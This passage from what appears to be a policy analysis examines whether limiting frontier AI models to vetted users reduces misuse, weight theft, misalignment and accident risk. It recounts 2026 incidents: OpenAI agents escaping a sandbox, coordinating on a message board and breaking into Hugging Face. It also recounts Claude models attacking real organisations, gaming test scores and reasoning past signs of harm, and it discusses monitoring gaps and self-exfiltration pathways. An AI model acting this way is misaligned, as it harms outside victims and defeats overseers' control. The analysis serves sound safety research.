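DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which produced training material on reasoning as well as answers. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

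Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access through proxy services that resell it. These services run large networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each account that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy Claude's abilities with those of unrelated customers. A single request usually looked harmless, but Anthropic noticed the campaigns because thousands of similar requests aimed at the same narrow skill came from coordinated accounts.

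Anthropic attributed each campaign with high confidence, using evidence such as internet addresses, payment patterns and data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It competes with the companies it accused, and it used the case to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a sceptical reaction, in which critics pointed out that Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books it had allegedly used for training. That criticism raises a fair question about who may learn from whose work, but it doesn't cast doubt on Anthropic's figures for the campaigns.

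The US government has since taken Anthropic's side. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of industrial-scale distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. In talks that July, according to Reuters, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. It is standard and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

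Reuters also found disagreement about how much distillation matters. An unnamed US official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several. The value of limited deployment depends partly on who is right, because withholding a model could delay a Chinese equivalent substantially if developers there rely mainly on American models' outputs, but only slightly if they would have built it anyway.

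### How a short list slows a copier

There is no public evidence that anyone has distilled a model while only vetted users had access to it. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) mentions the only distillation case in Anthropic's September report that involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, but that case may well have concerned Fable 5 after its public release.

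A company trying to copy a model would find a vetted scheme much harder to use. Suppose it hijacks one member's account and sends 1,000 requests a day, few enough to pass as normal work. It would need five months to match DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, more than nine years to match Moonshot's 3.4 million, and about 36 years to match MiniMax's 13 million. Even with ten hijacked accounts, matching MiniMax's total would take three and a half years, by which time the model would be long out of date. The proxy networks escaped bans because new accounts were easy to get, but a vetted organisation's account would be much harder to replace.

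The DeepSeek figure weakens this argument. It was less than 1% of the total, yet Anthropic thought it worth reporting beside the others, which suggests that a modest number of well-chosen exchanges can be useful. A copier that already has a strong model and wants one skill, such as writing exploits, needs less material than one that wants a general assistant. Some members could also send far more than 1,000 requests a day without raising suspicion, because a security firm that scans millions of lines of code generates heavy traffic. If such a member is exempt from data retention, its staff could pass on saved answers without the developer seeing an odd request.

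Distillers could also get past the entry checks. Anthropic reported in February that distillers had most often set up fraudulent accounts through its programmes for education, startups and security research. Those programmes were easier to join than Glasswing, but the fraud shows that distillers are willing to pose as security researchers.

The public release of Fable 5 also weakened the protection that limited deployment gives against distillation. The model's safeguards make it hard for a copier to collect exploits, but the Chinese campaigns mainly sought coding, reasoning and tool use, which Fable 5 offers openly. Skill at finding software flaws probably depends largely on those abilities, so a company could distil them from the public model and then train its own model to find flaws.

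### What a stolen copy undoes

A stolen login and a stolen model are very different losses.

| What the thief takes | What the thief can use | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| A vetted user's login | The model, with whatever safeguards apply to that user | Watch the requests and close the account |
| Answers for distillation | An imitation, usually weaker, with none of the developer's filters | Cut off further answers |
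| The weights | The whole model, on the thief's own computers | Nothing |

Limited deployment depends on vetting users before granting access and monitoring them afterwards. Each can make up for some failures of the other, since monitoring may catch an impostor who passed the vetting. Neither works against someone who steals the model's weights, because the thief needs no approval and leaves no logs with the developer. The thief can also train the model to stop refusing requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that thieves don't face the legal and commercial pressures that make a company careful.

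The damage from a theft depends on what the thief does with the copy. In the earlier example, vetting cut expected harm from 2.0 units to 0.82, a reduction of 1.18. If a criminal steals the weights and publishes them, everyone vetting kept out gains access, and the whole reduction is lost. If one of the five state groups steals them and keeps them secret, its chance of access rises from 0.8 to 1, which adds only 0.04 units. That 0.04 is too low, because a state with its own copy can work without refusals or monitoring and would gain more from the model than it could through a hijacked account. Even so, a theft by a state helps amateurs less than a leak by an enthusiast, as long as the state has better security than the company it stole from.

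If a stolen model were published, not every amateur could run it right away, because a model that takes up terabytes needs a rack of expensive chips. But people can rent chips, and criminals who already resell stolen access to models could run a stolen one for paying customers.

### Does holding a model back make it a bigger prize?

Restriction could encourage theft, because a hacker who can buy a model has less reason to steal it. The Russian-speaking criminals who attacked AI companies in search of an unreleased Claude model already had keys to the released ones. Tom's Hardware makes a similar point about Mythos Preview, which attracted people besides the banks and software companies on its access list. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell also shows intelligence services which one to steal.

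The same reasoning applies to companies that distil models. While a model is on sale somewhere, a Chinese developer can get its answers through a reseller with little risk. If limited deployment closes that route, stealing the weights becomes more attractive to anyone able to try, including a government that wants to help its own industry. Yildirim reports that officials in Washington already fear that Chinese hackers will steal Anthropic's secrets and use them to match or overtake its models.

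Restricting a model probably has little effect on whether states try to steal it, because its abilities attract them more than its scarcity does. They would want the weights of a public model too, since a private copy has no refusals or monitoring. Restriction may make a model more attractive to hobbyists and ordinary criminals, as the Discord group's interest in unreleased models suggests, but they are the least able to steal weights. It most plausibly changes the decision to attempt theft for groups in between, such as crime syndicates with skilled members. These are roughly the attackers that SL3 is meant to stop and SL2 is not.

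A developer that restricts a model because of its hacking ability therefore also has good reason to guard the weights more closely. Anthropic's policy does not require this. It sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but none for cyberattacks, as the security blog ai.rud.is (2026) points out. The blog adds that offensive hacking nonetheless shaped more of Anthropic's August risk report than any other subject did, and that its influence extended to the appendix on the security of weights.

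## Does it reduce the risk from a misaligned model?

Limited deployment controls which people use a model, but misalignment risk comes from the model itself, even when every user is honest. The three tests for vetting therefore don't apply. The model doesn't have to come through the vetted channel, because it runs on the developer's computers from the first day of its training. Its chance of access in the sum for expected misuse harm is therefore 1 before the developer chooses any users. Checking users doesn't help predict how the model will behave, and an open-weight substitute doesn't change what a misaligned model does with the access it already has.

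Restricting deployment could still help indirectly, by limiting how much the model runs and which systems it can reach. How much this helps depends on when a model can first do damage, and evidence from 2026 suggests that can be well before it has any customers.

### From training to a partner's network

Developers teach models complex tasks partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Many tasks involve running code, so the model works as an agent inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep its actions from affecting anything else. Few sandboxes are completely sealed. At OpenAI in spring 2026, for example, agents could fetch standard software packages from an internal service that had its own internet connection.

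According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file it could not get and left a note on that service asking other agents for it. Agents in separate runs found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. By 26 May some agents had also used it to reach the internet. OpenAI was still training the models and had not intended the service to be used in either way.

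Testing can be riskier than training because developers often switch safeguards off for it. This makes sense because testers learn little from a model that refuses to attack a test system about what it could do if someone got past its refusals. But a powerful model may then have the least protection around it while its developer is still finding out what it can do.

Internal deployment gives a model access to the developer's most valuable systems. Agents write the company's code, run its experiments and help build later models. Anthropic estimates that Claude now leads 26% of its AI development work, according to a list of criticisms of the company reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A misaligned agent doing this work could tamper with the research meant to detect misalignment.

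Internal safeguards can lag behind the ones customers face. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, as telling a September briefing that models inside the laboratories "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse, up to April 2026, in filters Anthropic had introduced for its customers. These filters guard against misuse, but an internal monitor for misaligned behaviour could lapse in the same way.

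Limited deployment affects the risk from a misaligned model only at the last stage, by limiting which outside organisations can connect the model to their own systems.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, during an internal test. OpenAI had turned off its usual production safeguards to run ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The agents escaped their test environment and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks, and broke in by exploiting flaws in its software and using login credentials that other people had left exposed online.

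According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers between 11 and 13 July and took full control of at least one. They obtained internal credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also entered an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used someone's account at another service to store material.

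OpenAI was also a victim. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents could read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

The agents that did most of this ran on a research prototype that OpenAI calls Internal Model 1. It was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a small number of staff used it, and OpenAI never meant to release it. A test version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards played a smaller part. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 approved customers in June. That customer list was as short as any in 2026, but it didn't affect what either model did inside OpenAI.

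The activity went unnoticed, or noticed and misunderstood, for a long time.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' activity; they decide not to stop the test |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of the package service, and take it offline |
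| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion, without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the intrusion to its own models |

The alert that led OpenAI to stop the agents came eleven days after they returned to the internet and nearly eight weeks after the first sighting by staff. Hugging Face's security team had already detected and contained the intrusion by then. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, and that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant.

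A limited deployment depends on the developer noticing when something goes wrong with a few known users. In this case, OpenAI failed for weeks to recognise what its model was doing on its own computers, where it had the most information and authority to intervene.

### Whether the agents were misaligned

By late August, OpenAI had judged that the agents' actions were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. Its first statement, on 21 July, had given some support to the argument that the agents were only obeying when they hacked, since OpenAI had asked them to solve hacking problems. The statement described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test (OpenAI, 2026).

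The later judgement fits the evidence better. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the public ExploitGym instructions tightly limit the target and method, so attacking an outside company broke them. At least one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning, then returned to the goal of finding a solution.

OpenAI traced the behaviour to four patterns: cheating to raise a score, persisting with tasks that looked impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. When one agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

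Most of the agents had already obtained the right answers by cheating. They kept going because they had read that the public version of the test also checks how a solver found the answer. OpenAI's internal version did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

Training had encouraged some of these habits. During a run that contributed to Internal Model 1, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and they sometimes earned rewards for it. No outside users were involved. Restricting release cannot prevent a fault that arises earlier, in training, but it can limit where the fault later does harm.

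Outsiders have checked part of this account. Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. Redwood Research took no payment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concentrates on 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had asked the investigators to examine, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes. The warnings OpenAI missed in May and June and the company's response fell outside that period, so the account of the delay is OpenAI's own.

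OpenAI also concluded that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If so, the same model would have been monitored more closely in public use than it was inside OpenAI. The company reached this conclusion after the incident, when it knew what to look for, and the guardrails might still miss a new one. Even so, the conclusion is evidence against the idea that a model is safest when only its developer can use it.

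Other cases occurred in 2026. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, discusses another internal model that misbehaved, leading OpenAI to take it offline temporarily and build new safeguards. Gioino reports that in September OpenAI disclosed another escape from a test environment and paused training for the second time in three months. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models broke into real systems during pre-release testing.

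### What agents could do inside four developers

METR had tried to measure this danger before the break-in. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assessed whether agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and confidential information about how they used and monitored AI.

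METR organised the evidence by means (the harm that agents were able to do), motive (whether they might attempt it) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would let them succeed). It concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but that they lacked the means to make one robust enough to survive a determined effort to find it and shut it down.

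METR (2026) summarizes its work, which draws on tests of what agents can do and on incidents in real use. It reports that agents can now recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, a task that would take a person weeks. It also plots incidents by how deceptive the agent was and how far it knowingly went beyond what its user had asked, for example by breaking out of a sandbox.

The summer's events roughly matched what METR had described. OpenAI's agents acted without permission for weeks, created 22 administrator accounts and spread their messages over 311 repositories. Once staff understood what they had found, they removed all of these within hours. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

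The method probably made the findings more reassuring than they should have been. Any of the four companies could have withdrawn before approving its information for publication, without the public learning that it had taken part. Companies could remove confidential details, and METR sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that it thought was neither firmly defensible nor important to its conclusions. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions and describes these compromises openly, but an outsider can't tell from the result which developer had the weakest controls.

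### Eight pathways to harm

In its *Risk Report* (2026), released in August, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. The assessment centres on Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, so Anthropic thought the risk had risen even though the public could use neither model.

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an essay on LessWrong, treats misalignment as the most formal of the three threats Anthropic analysed. The analysis covers eight pathways, all named in Anthropic's February report, by which a misaligned model might contribute to a catastrophe. The right-hand column shows where the model would have to be working.

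| Pathway | Where the model would be |
|---|---|
| Quietly doing worse than it could across safety research | Inside the developer |
| Sabotaging particular safety projects | Inside the developer |
| Planting hidden weaknesses in code to help later misaligned models | Inside the developer |
| Corrupting the training data of later models | Inside the developer |
| Copying its own weights out and running independently | Mainly inside the developer |
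| Keeping unauthorised copies running within the company | Inside the developer |
| Sabotaging research at other well-funded AI developers | At an outside organisation |
| Distorting decisions within major governments | At an outside organisation |

Six of the eight pathways to harm from a misaligned model don't require any customers. Withholding the model from everyone outside the developer would close only the other two, which run through other AI developers and governments. Limiting access to a short list of vetted users doesn't close even those. Google and Microsoft, both AI developers, were among the launch partners of Project Glasswing, and the US National Security Agency reportedly had Mythos Preview by late April. The organisations that a developer vets most carefully are often in a position to let a model distort a government's decisions, while a lone subscriber is not.

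Anthropic judges that catastrophic harm from outside use is unlikely compared with harm from internal use, at least for the kinds of misalignment it already knows about or that appear only in certain contexts. This is plausible because outside customers do much less of the research that these pathways to harm would exploit, and most presumably give agents narrower permissions than an AI company gives its own. An earlier pilot report (Anthropic, 2025) also concentrated on use within Anthropic or a major government. If Anthropic's judgment is right, limited deployment mainly affects the smaller part of the risk, which comes from outside use.

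Anthropic's reassurance rests mostly on what it believes about its models. It thinks they are unlikely to be good at acting covertly and very unlikely to have a severe, general and undetected misalignment. If a model did have such a flaw, Anthropic rates its safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It still analysed this risk for Mythos Preview despite the short customer list, releasing a separate misalignment assessment, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the day it announced the model to about fifty organisations.

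Anthropic's internal monitoring has had gaps. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* points to a case, which the company disclosed in August, where unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company has since extended after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. It also paused some high-risk training environments until people could review them. All of these measures act on the model, and Anthropic could adopt them regardless of how many customers it had.

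### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR agreed with Anthropic's rating but not with the reasons for it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October. Their best guess was that the risk in July was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on the safeguards or on alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

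This was a fairly light review. It relied only on Anthropic's internal copy of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing. The review's central finding is still uncomfortable for a company that holds back its strongest models. If the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, that protection shrinks with each new model, and the developer's own staff are usually the first to use one.

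A second review had much more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from AI systems doing AI research was low for the models of mid-July. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this risk. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster.

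That explanation is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders to trust METR's judgement. The more research agents carry out inside a company, the larger the share of the total risk that limited deployment can't reduce by vetting customers.

### How far the law reaches inside a developer

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is one of the few laws that mention internal use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of that risk. The law lets developers choose their own safeguards.

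Its rules on reporting incidents are narrower. A developer must report a loss of control that kills or injures someone. It must also report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so whether a developer had to report something like it could depend on how the developer interpreted the agents' deception.

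Mowshowitz quotes a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Both may be right, because the law requires developers to explain their approach and then follow it, which is easier when the explanation is vague.

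Most duties in the European Union's AI Act apply when a developer places a model on the European market, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. A prototype that a company never sells, such as Internal Model 1, therefore falls largely outside it. A developer that supplies a model commercially in the EU, even to a handful of vetted customers, takes on the Act's duties for general-purpose models. For the most powerful models, these include assessing and reducing serious risks from development as well as use. Limited deployment in Europe therefore has an advantage over internal use, because it brings the model under more supervision.

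### What fewer users and fewer copies are worth

If a misaligned model misbehaves at a steady rate per hour of work, limiting its deployment reduces incidents by reducing those hours. The model might also behave well in ordinary conversations but badly under unusual instructions, which the public would write far more often than fifty companies would. Some members of the public would try to provoke bad behaviour for fun.

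The same kind of sum that worked for misuse can show how much this matters:

Expected misalignment harm = Σ (hours × rate of misbehaviour × chance nobody stops it × harm)

The sum now runs over the places where the model works instead of types of attacker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents seriously misbehave once every million hours wherever they run.

| Where agents work | Hours | Chance nobody stops it | Harm each time | Expected harm |
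|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the developer | 10 million | 0.5 | 10 | 50 |
| Vetted users | 2 million | 0.3 | 5 | 3 |
| The public | 100 million | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10 |

Keeping the model from the public removes 10 of the 63 units of harm, or 16%, although the public accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the hours. That share depends heavily on how much harm a public copy can do. If each public incident caused 5 units instead of 0.5, restriction would remove 100 of 153 units, or 65%. Someone who believes that ordinary users will soon give agents control of bank accounts, company networks and laboratory equipment should therefore value restriction much more than the 16% figure implies.

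Serving the public takes many chips, and a company that withholds its best model can use some of them for its own research. In the example, moving 2 million of the 100 million hours to internal use would add 10 units of expected harm and cancel the whole benefit. Limited deployment doesn't prevent this. A few people with access can also run many copies of the model, since one researcher can run thousands of agents. Internal Model 1 had few users, but its agents still pooled their work across separate tests.

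Restriction also makes a model easier to withdraw. After the break-in, OpenAI stopped all training and use of Internal Model 1 by 25 July and had to inform only its own staff, though it found one more version from the same model family still running on 29 July. But a publicly hosted model is also fairly easy to withdraw, as Anthropic showed with Fable 5 in June, whereas a misaligned open-weight model would keep running wherever people had copied it.

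A small release also makes rare faults harder to find. If a model misbehaves in one conversation in a million, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 1% in 10,000 conversations with vetted users, but nearly 100% in 10 million public conversations. A developer that goes straight from a small trial to giving agents wide permissions may discover the fault only when those agents can do serious harm. Restricting release is most useful if the developer uses the time to test the model in unusual situations, instead of relying on a lack of incidents among careful customers.

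Vetted access may also help by preparing the targets. Hugging Face's staff were investigating the intrusion with open-source models when OpenAI contacted them, and OpenAI then admitted the company to its trusted-access scheme so that it could use stronger ones. A well-equipped defender may stop a misaligned agent as readily as it would a human hacker, though vetted access doesn't make any model less likely to misbehave. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open-weight ones, to reach similar abilities soon, and vetting customers will not control how those models behave.

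### Fewer safeguards around sensitive systems

Vetted users are few, but their access is often more dangerous than the public's. In the upper access tiers, the model refuses less, and some of the work involves systems such as power grids. A model that exceeds its instructions in a chat window usually produces unwanted text, but an agent that does so while connected to a control system could cause a shutdown.

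Removing a model's refusals so that it will write exploits for an authorised tester does not in itself make it misaligned. But safeguards that block dangerous requests also block some dangerous steps that a model takes on its own initiative, so lifting them might remove protection against both. Mythos 5 has already acted beyond its brief while an outside evaluator was testing it with its cyber safeguards off.

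Honest customers would not necessarily notice a misaligned model misbehaving. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues placed leading models in simulated high-stakes jobs and observed agents covertly changing code, helping users commit fraud and mislabelling records in ways that affected later decisions. Experimental scenarios like these can exaggerate how often a model would do such things in ordinary work. They still matter for vetted access because security firms use agents to read millions of lines of code that their staff can't fully check, so a covert change could stay in place for months.

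Strict limits on what the agent can access and change would help more than further checks on the firm. A customer can give the agent a copy of the system instead of the live one, require a person to approve every change, and keep logs that the agent cannot edit. Developers can insist on these limits much more easily with fifty or two hundred partners than with millions of subscribers, and this may be the most useful protection against misalignment that a short customer list offers. That advantage depends on developers making the limits a condition of access, and the published entry requirements of the 2026 schemes focus on who the customer is.

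## Does it reduce accidents?

Honest users can cause accidents, so checking an applicant's intentions can't prevent them. But limited deployment also means that people use the model less, and each use is a chance for something to go wrong. The strongest case that it reduces accidents is simple multiplication:

Expected accident harm = number of uses × chance of an accident per use × harm per accident

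Restricting access greatly reduces how much a model is used. If the public would run 10 million tasks a day and vetted users run 100,000, keeping the public out removes 99% of the tasks. All else equal, it would also remove 99% of the expected harm, without anyone having to judge an applicant's character.

### When a few users do riskier work

Developers choose vetted users partly for the importance of their systems, and a mistake in a bank's payment software can do more damage than a mistake in a student's essay. Accidents could therefore be equally common among vetted users and other users but do very different amounts of damage.

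| Users | Tasks a day | Accidents per million tasks | Harm per accident | Expected harm a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 10 million | 1 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Banks and infrastructure operators | 100,000 | 1 | $5 million | $500,000 |

The banks and operators run one task for every hundred that the public runs, yet they account for five times as much harm. If both groups had the same accident rate per task, they would cause equal harm when an accident at a bank or operator did 100 times as much damage as one among the public, or $1 million. If banks and operators had ten times as many accidents per task, each accident would need to do only ten times as much damage.

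Restriction still helps in this example, because the banks would use a public model too. A full release would produce $600,000 of expected harm a day, and keeping the public out reduces that to $500,000. Restriction therefore cuts tasks by 99% but expected harm by only a sixth. A small change in the banks' behaviour could cancel this gain by raising their accident rate from 1 to 1.2 per million tasks, which would bring total expected harm back to $600,000.

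Such a rise is plausible if vetted users work with fewer safeguards, broader permissions or longer tasks than the public.

People who can't get the new model also keep using older ones, which may make more mistakes. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a coding test in which researchers wrote the start of the model's reply. Mythos Preview went on to take destructive actions in 18 to 25% of cases, compared with 40 to 48% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. In the example, withholding the better model would add $100,000 of harm a day if the public's older model caused two accidents per million tasks instead of one. However, people tend to trust a stronger model with more, so its rarer accidents could do more damage.

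Anthropic did not assume that its chosen customers would avoid accidents. According to the same notes, it urged Project Glasswing users not to deploy Mythos Preview without monitoring.

### Four incidents at one testing partner

The best-documented accidents of 2026 happened while organisations that developers trusted were using models with the public safeguards off. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes three cases in which Claude models entered the systems of real organisations. A later search found a fourth.

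All four happened in tests built by Irregular, a company that evaluates models for several developers. Each was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a wrong setting had left the test machines connected, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew.

| Model | Harm to real organisations | Response to signs that the target was real |
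|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems | Had tried to abandon the task but could not end it |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared the fictional target's name, took credentials, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised the company as real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database | Reasoned that everything was simulated and continued |
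| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |

The package Mythos 5 published was online for about an hour before the public registry's own security systems removed it. The security company was uninvolved until its scanner, which automatically installs new packages to check them for malware, installed this one. The model then used credentials it collected from the scanner to go further into the company's systems.

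The incidents went unnoticed for much longer. Anthropic found the first three on 24 July, a day after it started looking, and the earliest of them had taken place in April. The fourth took place in January and was discovered about seven months later, in August. Anthropic told Irregular and the victims of the first three on 27 July. The two organisations it was able to reach had not detected the activity.

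Anthropic had been monitoring some high-risk tests live, but for most it only ran automated checks on a sample of the records afterwards. Both companies could have found the open connection by checking for it before the tests began. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*, Zack Korman, who runs the security company Embroidery, says the incidents "reveal how little care" went into designing and securing such tests. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a policy centre at Georgetown University, blamed how fast the companies were moving.

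Six of the 141,006 runs were involved in the first three incidents, or about one in 23,500. That is about 40 times the invented rate in the example, but the two are not really comparable, since each of these runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours and explicitly told the model to attack something. The figure is also a minimum, because Anthropic's first search missed the runs involved in the fourth incident.

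### From operational failure to misalignment

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been instructed to break into a network and told in the prompt that there was no internet access. When they came across real companies, they wrote in their reasoning as if those companies were simulated parts of the exercise. On that account, a person had left internet access available and the models had done what they were instructed to do.

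In September Anthropic withdrew part of this judgement, conceding that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. Its researchers had since rerun the models from particular points in the incidents after editing the evidence in front of them. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it mistook the internet for a simulation, stronger signs that the setting was real should have stopped it. Those signs made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but only unambiguous evidence meaningfully changed what it did.

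The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same test results one at a time, without the rest of the history. These copies were much more likely to judge that the results came from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in a way that favoured carrying on, which it calls biased reasoning. It named recklessness as the other fault, meaning a readiness to keep pursuing a task even when that could cause harm.

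By contrast, Opus 4.7 acknowledged that its target was real but assumed the exercise covered it, and it attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal model stopped on its own during the incident but continued in most reruns, so its stopping may have been luck.

Both descriptions are partly right, and they point to different remedies. Sealing the test environment would have prevented all four incidents despite the models' faults, and a better-behaved model would have stopped even in an unsealed environment. In a replica of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, which is too often to rely on the model alone.

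Anthropic found that the cyber-request filters in its public model, Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The trusted tester had a version without those filters, so in this respect a member of the public using Fable 5 was less likely to cause such an accident than an approved specialist using Mythos 5.

### An evaluator that left the internet on

Irregular's open connection was a mistake, but open connections were standard practice at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that staff allowed internet access so that models could download tools and tests would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. Developers trusted AISI enough to let it switch off their cyber filters.

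In late July 2026, AISI ran one security exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but noted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant.

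The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. AISI's security team then noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped every run within about an hour. That was far quicker than the months in Anthropic's case, but the team found the problem through general network monitoring, because AISI was not monitoring the test itself. AISI also admitted it had not revisited its judgement about internet access quickly enough as models improved.

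In some runs, a mistake in the prompt left the agent with no apparent solution within the permitted scope. AISI thinks seemingly impossible tasks push models towards breaking the rules. It doesn't consider this a full explanation, because Mythos 5 also overstepped when the instructions were correct.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. That rate is not a valid estimate for a bank that uses the model to review code, because the exercise was difficult, it called for an attack, and nobody had told the agent to stay off the internet or leave real people alone. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests.

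*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. This makes it harder to attribute the behaviour to confusion about a test. The study found similar but less pronounced results in models from other companies.

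AISI wrote that harm may come from capable agents in an "internal research or privileged-access setting", as well as from people who deliberately misuse public models. Limited deployment creates privileged access by design, and each approved organisation that receives a model with its filters off is another such setting.

### One contractor, three developers

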